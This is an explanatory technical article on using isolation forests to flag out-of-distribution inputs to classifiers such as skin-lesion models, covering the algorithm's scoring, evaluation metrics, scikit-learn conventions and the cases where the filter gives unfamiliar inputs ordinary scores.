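# Isolation forests as a filter for inputs a classifier should not trust

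## What does it mean to screen a classifier's inputs?

An isolation forest is a method for finding unusual data points, published by Liu, Ting and Zhou in 2008. It divides a sample of data with random splits and scores each point by how few splits separate it from the rest. A classifier is a program that assigns every input to one class from a fixed list. Researchers have added isolation forests to classifiers to flag inputs unlike the training data. An operator can then withhold the classifier's answer on a flagged input, or have someone check it.

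Skin-lesion classifiers show why someone would want to screen a classifier's inputs. In 2019 the International Skin Imaging Collaboration, which keeps a public archive of skin images, ran a contest. Entrants got 25,331 training images covering eight diagnoses, including melanoma and ordinary moles. The test set held 8,238 images, and about a quarter of them showed something outside the eight, such as a scar, eczema or an infection. Combalia, Codella and colleagues (2022), in *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis*, found that the 25 best algorithms labelled 47% of those unfamiliar images as cancers. The most common wrong label was basal cell carcinoma, probably because that cancer is pink, like most scars and rashes. In a clinic, labels like these would lead to needless biopsies. Developers can also leave unfamiliar images out of their tests. *Calibration-Aware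 Heterogeneous Multimodal Ensemble for Multi-Class Skin Lesion Diagnosis* describes an eight-class classifier whose developers dropped the 2,047 "unknown" images and scored it on the other 6,191.

A classifier that ends in a softmax cannot output "none of these". The softmax raises e to the power of each class's raw score, then divides each result by their total. The resulting probabilities always sum to 1 over the known classes, even when the picture shows none of them.

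A classifier often gives one class most of the probability even when the input is unfamiliar, because the exponential turns a small lead in raw score into a large lead in probability. With two classes, a lead of 3 in raw score gives the leader 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its top class a probability of 91% on average.

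*Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that ReLU networks, a very common type built from piecewise linear functions, become nearly certain of one class when almost any input is multiplied by a large enough number. Beyond some point, the scaled input stays inside a single linear piece, where each class's raw score changes at a constant rate. The score that rises fastest pulls ahead of the others without limit, so the probability of its class approaches 100%. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values have a maximum, but a column in a table of measurements may not have one.

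One remedy is to add a "none of these" class, as the skin contest did. The 25 best algorithms used it correctly on 11% of the unfamiliar images, which is what guessing among nine labels would achieve. The best-performing team had even gathered extra training images of healthy skin, warts and cysts. Training on collected outliers can work much better. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Outlier Detection Methods* (Diers and Pigorsch, 2022) reports good results on ordinary photographs, using food pictures to represent everything unfamiliar. But someone has to choose these example outliers, which an isolation forest doesn't need.

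### Familiar and unfamiliar inputs

An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from a different source than the classifier's training data or is of a kind absent from that data. Otherwise, it is in-distribution. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, formally defines OOD inputs as those concentrated where the training distribution has practically no probability. Its example is a photograph of a car given to an animal classifier.

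Their definition applies to pairs of an input and its true label. So a photograph of a rash counts as OOD for the skin classifier even if it looks exactly like a carcinoma, because "rash" never occurred as a label. No filter could catch this case, because a filter uses only the photograph.

Researchers divide OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes such as airplanes and birds, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples, as near OOD. They count digits, textures and scenery as far OOD because these differ in both subject and low-level statistics. Near cases matter most in dermatology. In *Does Your Dermatology Classifier Know What It Doesn't Know?*, Roy, Ren and colleagues (2021) used a collection in which 26 common conditions made up about 80% of cases and hundreds of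 rarer ones made up the rest. A rare skin disease is near OOD for that collection, while a picture that shows no skin is far OOD and much easier to detect.

The boundary between near and far is not entirely firm. ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection, has 1,000 classes, which are too varied to judge by subject what is close to them. Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted its OOD test sets by how badly existing detectors did on them, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses that split. "Near" then partly means "what detectors have missed so far", so detectors can be expected to do worse on it. The labels also vary between works. iNaturalist, a set of nature photographs, is far OOD in OpenOOD v1.5 and near OOD in the survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025).

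A known class can also turn up under new conditions. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) contrasts a bicycle, which is a new class for a system that has no bicycle class, with night-time, when the classes are familiar but the system will probably perform worse. Researchers call a new class semantic shift and a change of conditions covariate shift. A change of conditions can greatly reduce accuracy. In the skin contest, the 25 best algorithms recognised 83% of pigmented moles but only 35% of moles without pigment. For actinic keratosis, a sun-damage lesion, accuracy was 56% on images without hair and 36% on images with hair across the lesion.

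Zhang and colleagues treat a known class under new conditions as in-distribution: a blurry dog is still a dog, and the classifier ought to get it right. A filter that flags the blurry dog therefore earns a false alarm in their wider tests, even where the classifier would have got the dog wrong. For medicine this looks too strict to me-

dical researchers such as Hong and colleagues, who argue, as *OpenMIBOOD* (2025) reports, that the line between new conditions and near OOD does not fully carry over to medical images. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, likewise allow that a high-risk classifier should reject anything that departs from its training data. An isolation forest measures only how unusual an input's numbers are, so its score cannot separate a new disease from a new camera.

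### The filter as a second model

The filter is a separate model that gives each input a score. If the score reaches a chosen threshold, the filter flags the input; otherwise the classifier's answer goes through. The operator decides what happens to a flagged input. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a food-recognition app might refuse a selfie. A self-driving car should warn the driver and hand over control. Roy and colleagues propose that a skin classifier abstain and defer to a clinician.

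A separate filter leaves the classifier unchanged. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Skin Lesion Images with Deep Isolation Forest*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2020) compared their forest with a method that trains the network to output its own confidence. That extra training cut the network's average accuracy from 90% to 86%.

An isolation forest needs a feature vector, the list of numbers that describes an input. There are three places to get one.

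The simplest feature vector is the raw input. For a table of patients, it is the patient's row, with values such as age and blood pressure. Raw input works poorly for images. A colour picture of 448 by 448 pixels, the size that Roy and colleagues used, has 602,112 numbers, and each one carries almost no information about the subject. Diers and Pigorsch point out that common outlier detectors assume tabular data, so images need some transformation first.

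A neural network already performs such a transformation. Each layer turns its input into a new list of numbers, called hidden features, and the later lists tend to reflect what the picture shows more than the brightness of particular pixels. Li and colleagues take the hidden features from the last convolutional layer of a trained skin classifier. They fit one isolation forest per diagnosis, score each new image with every forest, and keep the most normal score.

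The third place to fit the forest is the classifier's output, the list of class probabilities, which is where Diers and Pigorsch fit theirs. This vector is short, with two numbers for a cats-and-dogs classifier and 196 for one that distinguishes 196 kinds of car, but it leaves out a lot of information about the input. With two classes, the probabilities sum to 1, so one number determines the other. If the network gives a strange input the same confident probabilities as a normal one, which Hein and colleagues proved can happen, no filter on the output can tell them apart.

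The usual alternatives to an isolation forest are two older scores, one computed from the classifier's output and the other from its hidden features. The first, maximum softmax probability, is the probability the classifier assigns to its top class, and a low value marks the input as suspect. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed it as a baseline. It can work even when unfamiliar inputs score 91%, as long as familiar inputs usually score higher.

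*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) scores an input by the Mahalanobis distance from its hidden feature vector to the nearest average vector of any class. This distance is scaled by the data's spread in each direction. The method assumes that the feature vectors of each class form one bell-shaped cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape.

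Li and colleagues tried an isolation forest because they doubted that assumption for skin lesions, which vary widely within one diagnosis.

The data the forest learns from also matters. In what Yang and colleagues call outlier detection, an analyst looks for bad records in a dataset that already contains them. The forest learns from those bad records along with the rest, and the method relies on their being few and different. A forest that screens a classifier's inputs usually learns from clean in-distribution data instead, and its splits are fixed before a new input arrives. A good result on a contaminated dataset is therefore weak evidence about screening.

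"Clean" is relative, since any stray image in the training set helps define what counts as normal. Diers and Pigorsch fit their forest on held-out validation images. This suits a filter on the output, because networks tend to give higher probabilities on images they trained on than on new ones.

### Measuring how well a filter works

The tests repeatedly use two measures. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a random OOD input scores as more anomalous than a random in-distribution one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The catch rate at 95% acceptance is the share of OOD inputs the filter flags when its threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs.

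Suppose a filter scores 20 in-distribution images and four OOD images, where a higher score means a more anomalous image. Eighteen of the in-distribution images score between 0.40 and 0.50, and the other two score 0.55 and 0.62. The OOD images score 0.70, 0.58, 0.52 and 0.39.

The AUROC is the fraction of pairs, each with one OOD image and one familiar image, in which the OOD image scores higher. Here there are 80 pairs. The OOD image at 0.70 outscores all 20 familiar images, the one at 0.58 outscores 19, the one at 0.52 outscores 18, and the one at 0.39 outscores none. The OOD image scores higher in 57 of the 80 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71. A threshold of 0.60 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images, but only one of the four OOD images scores above it, so the catch rate is just 25% despite the respectable-sounding AUROC.

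Papers rarely use the phrase "catch rate" and instead report either "TNR at 95% TPR" or "FPR at 95% TPR", where TPR, TNR and FPR stand for true positive, true negative and false positive rate. If in-distribution inputs count as the positives, a 95% TPR means the filter accepts 95% of them. The TNR is then the catch rate, the share of OOD inputs the filter flags. The FPR is the share it lets through, so the catch rate is 1 minus the FPR. Diers and Pigorsch report an average FPR of 0.56 for their forest, which means it caught 44% of OOD inputs on average.

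Some papers treat the OOD inputs as the positives instead, which changes what "FPR at 95% TPR" measures. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, it is the share of familiar inputs flagged by a threshold low enough to flag 95% of the OOD inputs. In the example, that threshold must flag all four OOD images, including the one at 0.39, so it also flags all 20 familiar images.

| Figure in the paper | Counted as positive | Catch rate at 95% acceptance | Value in the example |
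| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TNR at 95% TPR (Lee and colleagues, Li and colleagues) | in-distribution | the same number | 25% |
| FPR at 95% TPR (Diers and Pigorsch) | in-distribution | 100% minus the number | 75% |
| FPR at 95% TPR (Zhang and colleagues) | OOD | no conversion possible | 100% |

AUROC does not have this problem. As Hendrycks and Gimpel note, swapping the positives and negatives and reversing the sign of the scores leaves it unchanged.

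## How does an isolation forest turn random splits into a score?

An isolation forest scores each input by the number of random splits needed to isolate it. A random split is likely to fall in the empty space beside a point far from the rest, so isolating that point usually takes fewer splits than isolating one in a cluster.

Unlike most outlier detectors of its time, the isolation forest does not measure distances between points or estimate their density. Liu, Ting and Zhou described it at greater length in 2012.

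### Growing the trees

With the usual settings, the algorithm builds one isolation tree like this:

1. Draw 256 points at random from the training data.
2. Pick a feature at random, giving each feature the same chance.
3. Pick a split value uniformly at random between the lowest and highest values of that feature among the points.
4. Send the points below the split value to the left and the others to the right.
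5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 on each side. Stop when a side holds a single point or only identical points, or when it lies eight splits below the top.

The groups left at the end are the leaves of the tree. The algorithm then draws a fresh 256 points and builds another tree, repeating this until it has about 100. It does not use the classifier's labels at any step.

The path length of a point is the number of splits between the top of the tree and the point's leaf. For example, if the data has a single feature with training values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the first split is equally likely to fall anywhere between 1 and 10. Six of those nine units lie between 4 and 10, so two trees in three isolate the 10 with their first split, giving it a path length of 1. In the remaining trees, the first split removes some of the low values, and the 10 needs at least one more split. About one tree in 500 separates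 the 1, then the 2, then the 3, before it splits the 10 from the 4. The 3 can never be isolated by the first split, because it has neighbours on both sides.

The trees stay fixed when the forest scores a new input. In each tree, the input goes left or right at each split according to its value for the feature that split tests, until it reaches a leaf, and the forest records that leaf's path length.

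### Leaves that still hold several points

The limit of eight splits is the base-2 logarithm of 256, which is how many levels a perfectly balanced tree would need to separate 256 points. Random trees are not balanced, so many leaves at the limit still hold several points. Splitting those leaves further would mostly separate ordinary points from each other, since unusual points tend to be isolated within the first few splits.

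At the limit of eight splits, a leaf with 40 points lies in a much denser region than a leaf with one, but both are at the same depth. The algorithm corrects for this by adding to the path length the average number of further splits that a tree on the remaining points would need. This adds 2.57 for five points and 6.56 for 40, giving path lengths of 10.57 and 14.56. A leaf with one point gets no addition.

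### From path length to score

The forest averages a point's path length over all its trees and converts the average, E[h], into an anomaly score:

s = 2^(−E[h] / c(n)), where c(n) = 2H(n − 1) − 2(n − 1)/n

Here n is the size of the subsample, and H(k) is the harmonic number 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k. The quantity c(n) is a typical path length for a tree on n points, and the leaf correction uses the same function. For 256 points, c(n) is about 10.25. A point whose average path length equals c(n) scores 0.5, one with twice that path length scores 0.25, and one with a path length close to zero would score close to 1.

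The leaf correction matters a good deal here. Without it no path length could exceed 8, and no input could score below 0.58.

The formula for c(n) comes from binary search trees, which store sorted data. Each node holds a key, with smaller keys to its left and larger keys to its right. A search for a missing value follows the comparisons down to an empty slot. *Hybrid Isolation Forest* (Marteau, Soheily-Khah and Béchet, 2017), which reproduces the original pseudocode, explains that c(n) is the average length of such an unsuccessful search. An isolation tree has the same shape, with split values in place of keys and leaves in place of empty slots, so a tree with n leaves matches a search tree with n − 1 keys.

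The search-tree formula only approximates the average path length in an isolation tree. It assumes that keys are inserted in random order, which makes every key equally likely to end up at the top. An isolation tree cuts wide gaps more often than narrow ones, so with one feature the formula is exact only when the points are evenly spaced. For the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the expected path length averaged over the five points is exactly c(5), or 2.57. For 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, it is 2.66. Because c(n) depends only on the subsample size, the average for real data can lie somewhat above or below it.

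A score of 0.5 therefore marks a path of roughly average length, not a 50% chance that the input is anomalous. The formula doesn't account for how common anomalies are, so a dataset with none would still have scores on both sides of 0.5. Scores also don't span the full range from 0 to 1. With 256 points, a path needs at least one split, which caps the score at about 0.93. The longest possible path has eight splits and ends in a leaf with 248 points, which gives a minimum score of 0.29.

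A shorter average path always means a higher score, so converting path lengths to scores does not change the ranking of inputs or the AUROC. The normalisation is useful mainly for comparing forests with different subsample sizes.

### The exact answer for a single feature

With one feature, there is no need to simulate any trees. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Investigation on Inductive Bias of Isolation Forest*, give an exact formula for the expected path length of a training point, which they call its depth. It applies to trees built on the whole dataset, without subsampling, and grown until every point is alone. If a gap is the space between two neighbouring training values, then:

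expected path length = the sum, over all gaps, of (width of the gap) ÷ (distance from the point to the far end of the gap)

Zheng and colleagues prove this by treating the shrinking interval around a point as a random walk. A shorter argument also works. In the example, a split in the gap between 2 and 3 lies on the path of the 10 only if no earlier split has separated the 2 from the 10. The first split between 2 and 10 is equally likely to fall anywhere in those eight units, so it lands in the gap between 2 and 3 with probability 1/8. Each gap can add at most one split to the path, so adding up the probabilities for all the gaps gives the expected number of splits.

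Szalai and Horváth (2026), in *RIFT*, interpret each term in the formula as the apparent size of a gap seen from the point, which increases with the gap's width and decreases with its distance. The expected path length is the sum of these apparent sizes. The table shows the calculation for the five values, with c(5) = 2.57.

| Point | Gap 1–2 | Gap 2–3 | Gap 3–4 | Gap 4–10 | Expected path length | Score |
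| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 6/9 | 2.50 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 | 6/8 | 3.25 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 1/1 | 6/7 | 3.36 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/1 | 6/6 | 2.83 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1/9 | 1/8 | 1/7 | 6/6 | 1.38 | 0.69 |

A gap next to the point always counts as 1, however wide it is. For the 10, the other three gaps are so distant that together they add only 0.38. The 3 has a gap on each side, which makes 2, and the remaining gaps add 1.36.

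The 1 scores 0.51, although it is as close to its neighbour as the 2 is. Its path is shorter because it sits at the end of the row, with a gap on only one side. A threshold of 0.5 would flag both the 1 and the 10.

These numbers also hold for a forest with the usual settings, apart from chance variation. A subsample of up to 256 points includes all five. With five points, the height limit stops each path after at most three splits, and a leaf at that depth can hold at most two points. Separating two points takes exactly one more split, and the correction adds exactly one to the path length.

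Zheng and colleagues show that the expected path length of a new value between two neighbouring training values changes linearly from one to the other. A new input of 7 lies halfway between 4 and 10, so its expected path length is 2.11 and its score is 0.57. This is lower than the score of the training value 10, even though the training data contained nothing near 7. The path length stays constant beyond the largest training value, so an input of 1,000 scores the same as 10.

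Others had come close to a theoretical description of the forest's output before Zheng and colleagues presented their formula as the first. *On the statistical properties of the isolation forest anomaly detection method* (Pelletier, 2024) derives an analytical expression for the score with infinitely many trees. *AIDA* (2022), which introduces another isolation-based detector, derives the distribution of the number of splits needed to isolate the point at the end of a line.

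The formula does not carry over to two features, and averaging the expected path lengths calculated separately for each feature does not give the exact value. Zheng and colleagues tried this on four points, (1, 1), (2, 3), (3, 4) and (4, 5). For the first point, the average is 492/288, slightly more than the true value of 491/288. Averaging fails because the features do not act independently: a split on one also removes points from the other's range. Szalai and Horváth extend apparent size to several features by linking all the points with the shortest possible network. This gives a new detector, which matches an isolation forest exactly only when there is one feature.

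### Why units don't matter

Rescaling a feature leaves the score unchanged. Converting heights from metres to centimetres multiplies every gap between values by 100, but it also multiplies the range from which the algorithm draws its split value by 100, so each gap keeps the same chance of a split. The feature is also just as likely to be picked, because the algorithm ignores how widely a feature varies. Cortes, in *An Introduction to Isolation Forests*, counts this among the method's advantages. Detectors based on distance lack this advantage, so Szalai and Horváth have to rescale every feature before they run their own method.

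This holds only for changes that stretch or shift all the values equally. Taking logarithms changes the relative widths of the gaps. In the example, it shrinks the gap between 4 and 10 compared with the others, and the 10's score falls from 0.69 to 0.62.

### Why 256 points are enough

An isolation forest builds each tree on only 256 points, even though the training set may have a million, partly because extra points near an anomaly make it harder to isolate. If the sample also contained a 9.9, the expected path length of the 10 would rise from 1.38 to 2.36. A small subsample reduces this effect, known as masking, because it often includes only one member of a tight group of anomalies. Subsampling also widens the gap between an anomaly and the ordinary points nearest to it.

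How much a small subsample helps depends on the data. Szalai and Horváth varied the subsample size from 4 to 256 on five datasets. Their ensemble used trees of their own design, which follow links between points instead of random splits. On a set of mammography records with many near-identical anomalies, AUROC was 0.914 with four points per tree and 0.859 with 256. Larger subsamples did better on the other four datasets. On satellite images, for example, AUROC rose from 0.611 to 0.677. A filter that learns from clean training data has few clusters of anomalies to break up, so for screening, speed is probably the more dependable benefit of small subsamples.

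Small subsamples can also make rare but legitimate inputs look strange. A diagnosis that accounts for one in a thousand training images is absent from about 77% of subsamples of 256. In trees built from those subsamples, an image with that diagnosis has no training examples of the same diagnosis to share a path with. Li and colleagues' design avoids this problem by using a separate forest for each skin diagnosis.

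The subsample size largely determines the running cost. A tree on 256 points has at most 255 splits, however large the training set is. Scoring an input takes no more than eight comparisons per tree, or 800 for a forest of 100. IsoTree, the software package that Cortes's introduction accompanies, comes with timings for fitting 100 trees on a standard dataset:

| Points per tree | Time to fit 100 trees |
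| --- | --- |
| 256 | 0.0016 seconds |
| 1,024 | 0.0063 seconds |
| 10,000 | 0.085 seconds |

Szalai and Horváth ran a slower implementation on dozens of datasets. It took 0.12 seconds on 7,200 records with six features and 0.13 seconds on 7,603 records with 100 features, so the extra features added almost no time. On 19,020 records, a nearest-neighbour detector was slightly faster than the forest, taking 0.17 seconds to the forest's 0.19. A one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, took 7.6 seconds.

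### How many trees?

A single tree gives an unreliable path length. In the five-point example, the path length of the point at 10 is usually 1 but can be as high as 4, with a standard deviation of about 0.57. Averaging over independent trees divides this error by the square root of the number of trees. With 100 trees the standard deviation is about 0.06, which moves the score by roughly 0.01. Halving the error would take 400 trees.

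Zheng and colleagues prove that the average path length converges on its expected value as the number of trees grows. With M trees on n points, the chance that the average is off by ε or more is at most 2·exp(−2ε²M/n²). This bound is too loose to be useful at the normal settings. For 100 trees, 256 points and an error of one split, it is 1.99, though a probability can never exceed 1. Lowering it to 5% would take about 121,000 trees. The bound is weak because it allows for path lengths almost as large as the number of points, which hardly ever occur.

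Their experiments are more encouraging. They drew 100 values from each of three distributions, also used single features from three real datasets, and compared the forest's path lengths with those given by the exact formula. The error fell rapidly as the number of trees increased from 100 to 1,000. Cortes notes that the original paper treated 100 trees as enough, but finds that more trees slightly improve detection on satellite data.

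Two forests with the same settings and training data can disagree. Szalai and Horváth ran a 100-tree forest ten times on each of their smaller benchmark datasets, changing only the random seed. The average AUROC was 0.756, and the spread between runs was about 2% of that. A difference of a point or two between an isolation forest and another detector may therefore be luck, unless the researchers repeated the test with several seeds. Fixing the seed makes a deployed filter's scores reproducible, but making them more accurate requires more trees.

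### Settings and signs in scikit-learn

The documentation for scikit-learn's *IsolationForest*, the version in a widely used Python library, lists defaults that follow the original design closely:

| Setting | Default |
| --- | --- |
| Number of trees | 100 |
| Points per tree | 256, or all of them if there are fewer |
| Features available to each tree | all |
| Sampling | without replacement |
| Height limit | log₂ of the number of points per tree, rounded up |
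| Threshold | a score of 0.5 |
| Random seed | none, so results differ between runs |

Not everyone keeps to these values. Marteau and colleagues, for instance, used 512 trees with 64 points each.

The library's `score_samples` function returns −s, so lower numbers mean more anomalous inputs. `decision_function` adds 0.5 to that, which makes anomalies negative. An input that scores 0.69 by the original paper's formula gets −0.69 from `score_samples` and −0.19 from `decision_function`, and `predict` labels it −1, for outlier. An input that scores 0.40 gets −0.40 and 0.10, and the label 1. IsoTree keeps the original sign, so higher scores mean more anomalous inputs.

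Mixing up the two conventions can make a good filter look worse than chance. If a researcher counts OOD inputs as the positives and uses `score_samples` unchanged to calculate AUROC, a filter with a true AUROC of 0.80 appears to have one of 0.20.

The documentation explains the 0.5 threshold by saying that ordinary points score close to 0 and outliers close to −1. This is misleading because an ordinary point with an average path length scores −0.5, right at the threshold. A user can instead specify what share of the training data to treat as outliers, and scikit-learn sets the threshold to match. Before version 0.22, it did this by default with a share of 10%, so the same code can flag different inputs in older versions.

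## Which unfamiliar inputs get ordinary scores even with few features?

An isolation forest can give an ordinary score to an obviously strange input even when the data has only one or two features. This can happen when the input lies beyond the training range, falls in a gap between clusters, resembles a batch of bad training records, or lines up with a cluster along one axis. Adding more trees doesn't help, because it only brings the average path length closer to an expected value that is itself misleading.

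### Beyond the edge of the training data

An input's score stops rising at the edge of the training range, because an input beyond it falls into an existing leaf instead of getting its own. In a forest fitted on the values 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, every split value lies between 1 and 5, so an input of 1,000 takes the right branch at every split, as 5 does. Both have an expected path length of 2.08 and a score of 0.570, while 3 has an expected path length of 3 and a score of 0.445. Any threshold that flags 1,000 also flags the training values 1 and 5.

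This problem rarely arises in outlier detection, where the forest is trained on the outliers too. If 1,000 had been one of the training values, a huge gap would have separated it from the others. Nearly every tree would have isolated it with the first split, and it would have scored 0.79. A filter's forest is trained without the unfamiliar inputs, so its trees have no such gap to split.

*Anomaly Detection Forest*, by Sternby, Thormarker and Liljenstam, argues that training on normal data alone makes an isolation forest both flag legitimate inputs and miss anomalies. The leaves near the top of each tree all come from rare but legitimate training points, so similar legitimate inputs get high scores. A real anomaly gets a high score only if some training point was extreme in the same way. The paper also points out that the algorithm cannot split on a feature that never varies in the training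 data, so if a yes/no column is always "no" there, a "yes" has no effect on the score.

Their repair adds splits outside the range of the training points. Once a branch holds a tenth of the subsample or less, the algorithm stops dividing its points and places split values up to about one standard deviation beyond their range. The far side of such a split is an empty leaf, and an input that lands there gets a short path. Up to that distance, the further out an input is, the more likely it is to land in an empty leaf.

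Sternby and colleagues removed all anomalies from the training data before testing, which matches how a filter would be trained. Their forest had a higher average AUROC than the ordinary isolation forest on 10 of 14 public datasets. The average was 0.93 instead of 0.79 on handwritten digits and 0.98 instead of 0.85 on forest-cover records. It was lower on breast cancer data, at 0.953 instead of 0.995, where a few extreme training records had stretched the range.

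*On Detecting Clustered Anomalies Using SCiForest* (Liu, Ting and Zhou, 2010) describes a simpler fix. A split does not count towards the path length if the input lies too far outside the range of the training points at that split. The limit can be the full width of the range beyond either end. An input of 1,000 would then have a path length of zero and a score of 1.

When Cortes (2021), in *Isolation forests*, added this rule to an ordinary forest, the mean AUROC over 17 datasets barely changed, from 0.7908 to 0.7912. But Cortes scored each forest on the same data used to fit it, so the test included few points of the kind the rule is meant to catch.

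An input that is extreme in several features at once still gets an unusual score, even though its distance from the training data doesn't affect the score. Suppose the training data consists of the two-feature points (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

| Input | Expected path length | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any of the four training points | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| (10, 0) | 2.25 | 0.49 |
| (10, 10) | 1.63 | 0.59 |
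| (0, 0) | 3.00 | 0.38 |

The input (10, 0) goes the same way as (1, 0) at every split, so it gets the same score. The input (10, 10) goes to the outer side of every split. It usually reaches a leaf after only a few splits, and shares that leaf with (1, 0) in some trees and with (0, 1) in others. No training point is extreme in both features, so none has such a short average path. The input (1, 1) would also score 0.59, because the combination of extreme values raises the score regardless of how large they are.

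An input that is extreme in just one of many features is harder to catch, because few splits test that feature. In *Distribution and volume based scoring for Isolation Forests*, Dhouib, Wilms and Boes (2023) scattered 127 points over a ten-dimensional cube, with each feature running from 0 to 1, and added one outlier at 1.05 in one feature and 0.5 in the rest. The ordinary forest's average AUROC was 0.78. Using each point's most anomalous score from any single tree, instead of its average score across trees, raised the AUROC to 0.98, because a few trees happen to split on the right feature early.

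Giving more weight to the trees that find an input most anomalous is a risky fix. On 34 benchmark datasets, Dhouib and colleagues found that weighting those trees slightly more improved detection a little, but relying on a single tree made it much worse. Their outlier was also part of the training data, so the trees could split in the gap beside it. A new input with the same values would probably stand out less.

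### Gaps between clusters

A classifier's training data often forms at least one cluster for each class. An OOD input that shares some traits with two classes can fall between their clusters.

Zheng and colleagues worked out how far an anomaly must lie from the normal points before the forest gives it the shortest expected path. They compared the forest with a k-nearest-neighbour detector, which scores a point by its average distance to the k closest points. Their results cover a single feature, fully grown trees and anomalies that are already in the training data.

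In the table, U is the widest gap between neighbouring normal points. The ratio κ is U divided by the narrowest gap, and δ is U minus the narrowest gap. There are n₀ normal points and n₁ anomalies. "Order of" leaves out constant factors.

| Anomaly | Gap the forest needs | Gap k-nearest neighbours needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One point beyond the edge | more than U·κ | more than U + (k − 1)δ/2 |
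| One point in the middle | order of √(n₀κ) on both sides | order of kδ on both sides |
| A cluster beyond the edge | order of n₁²κ | order of kδ, if k is much larger than n₁ and much smaller than n₀ |

The U·κ condition guarantees that the forest ranks the edge anomaly first. If the gap's size is between U and U·κ, the forest may still rank it first, but some arrangements of the normal points prevent this. The analysis assumes that κ is at least √(n + 3), where n is the total number of points, or about 16 for 256 points. Zheng and colleagues checked this assumption on OpenML, a public collection of datasets, and found that it held for all but 13 of the 930,751 features without repeated values.

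The conditions under which the forest detects anomalies depend only on the data, while those for the nearest-neighbour detector also depend on a good choice of k. Zheng and colleagues consider this an advantage of the forest, but they also conclude that the forest is less sensitive to anomalies in the middle of the data.

Evenly spaced values show how large the difference can be. They fall outside the assumption about κ, but the exact path-length formula still applies. With 128 normal values on each side, an anomaly in the middle needs a gap of about 17 ordinary spacings on each side to get the shortest expected path. For an anomaly beyond the edge, any gap larger than one spacing is enough. A detector that uses the five nearest neighbours would rank the middle anomaly first once the gaps exceeded 2.2 spacings.

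An isolation forest is worse at flagging unfamiliar inputs in the middle of the training data, because isolating a point there takes a split in the gap on each side. Each split adds one step to the path, however wide the gap is.

A new input is even harder to catch, because it creates no gaps of its own. Its expected path length lies between those of the training values on either side. Suppose two classes form clusters of 128 evenly spaced values, and the gap between the clusters is ten spacings wide. Every input in the gap scores 0.54. Twenty of the 256 training values, all near the outer ends, score higher, so a threshold that accepts 95% of the training values also accepts every input in the gap. If the gap were as wide as each cluster, inputs in it would score 0.62, and only the two outermost training values would score higher.

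A separate forest for each class, as in Li and colleagues' skin-lesion filter, can raise the scores of inputs in such a gap. An input between the two clusters lies beyond the edge of both classes, so each forest gives it the score of an edge point. In the example, its score rises from 0.54 to 0.65, and the only cluster values that score as high are the four at the ends. This design works less well if a class has several subtypes, because there are then gaps within the class.

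With two or more features, an empty region surrounded by data can get the lowest score. In the four-point example, the empty centre (0, 0) scores 0.38, lower than any training point. Four points are an extreme case, but Dhouib and colleagues found a similar problem with 127 points on the surface of a sphere and a single anomaly at its centre. The centre is far from every other point, but its value on each individual feature is ordinary. The forest's AUROC fell sharply once there were more than two features.

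The number of splits doesn't reflect how much empty space a leaf covers, so several modified versions measure that space. Cortes compared the share of points on each side of a split with the share of the range that side takes up, so that a side with few points and a lot of space counts as more anomalous. The best version raised the mean AUROC over the 17 datasets from 0.791 to 0.798, but the results varied widely. AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.81 on satellite images and fell from 0.87 to 0.71 on forest-cover records.

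Another method, iNNE, replaces the trees with spheres. *Anomaly Detection Based on Isolation Mechanisms* (Cao, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it draws a sphere around each sampled training point, reaching as far as that point's nearest neighbour in the sample. Inputs outside every sphere get the highest possible score, including those in wide gaps between training points and those far beyond the training range.

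### Clusters of anomalies in the training data

The forest can also give bad inputs ordinary scores if its training data contains enough similar ones. Under Zheng and colleagues' conditions, the gap needed to detect a cluster of anomalies grows with the square of the cluster's size, so a cluster twice as large needs a gap about four times as wide.

Pelletier studied isolation forests with infinitely many trees as the amount of data grows. In the limit, the forest detects the data's support, the region where the training distribution puts its points. It no longer detects dense clusters of anomalies, which is the masking effect, because a dense cluster is part of the support even if its points are mistakes. Pelletier also found that the forest tolerates sparsely scattered anomalies in otherwise normal training data.

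With one feature, the forest can distinguish the support of the training data from the gaps between clusters. A point inside a cluster has close neighbours on both sides, while an input in a gap follows the same path as a training value at a cluster's edge, which has close neighbours on only one side. Ten times as much data adds about 4.6 splits to the path inside the cluster but only 2.3 at its edge, so inputs in gaps become easier to tell from points inside clusters.

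More data could therefore help with the two-cluster example, but only if each tree is built on all of it. With ten times as many values over the same range, or 2,560, the share of training values that score higher than the gap would fall from 8% to under 1%, and the filter would catch inputs in the gap. With the usual subsamples of 256, collecting more data makes little difference.

For a filter, masking is a problem only when the cluster of OOD inputs is in the training data. OOD inputs that arrive later cannot lower one another's anomaly scores, because the trees no longer change. A few stray photographs in a skin archive should do little harm, but several hundred near-identical pictures of a ruler could cause the forest to give later pictures of rulers ordinary scores.

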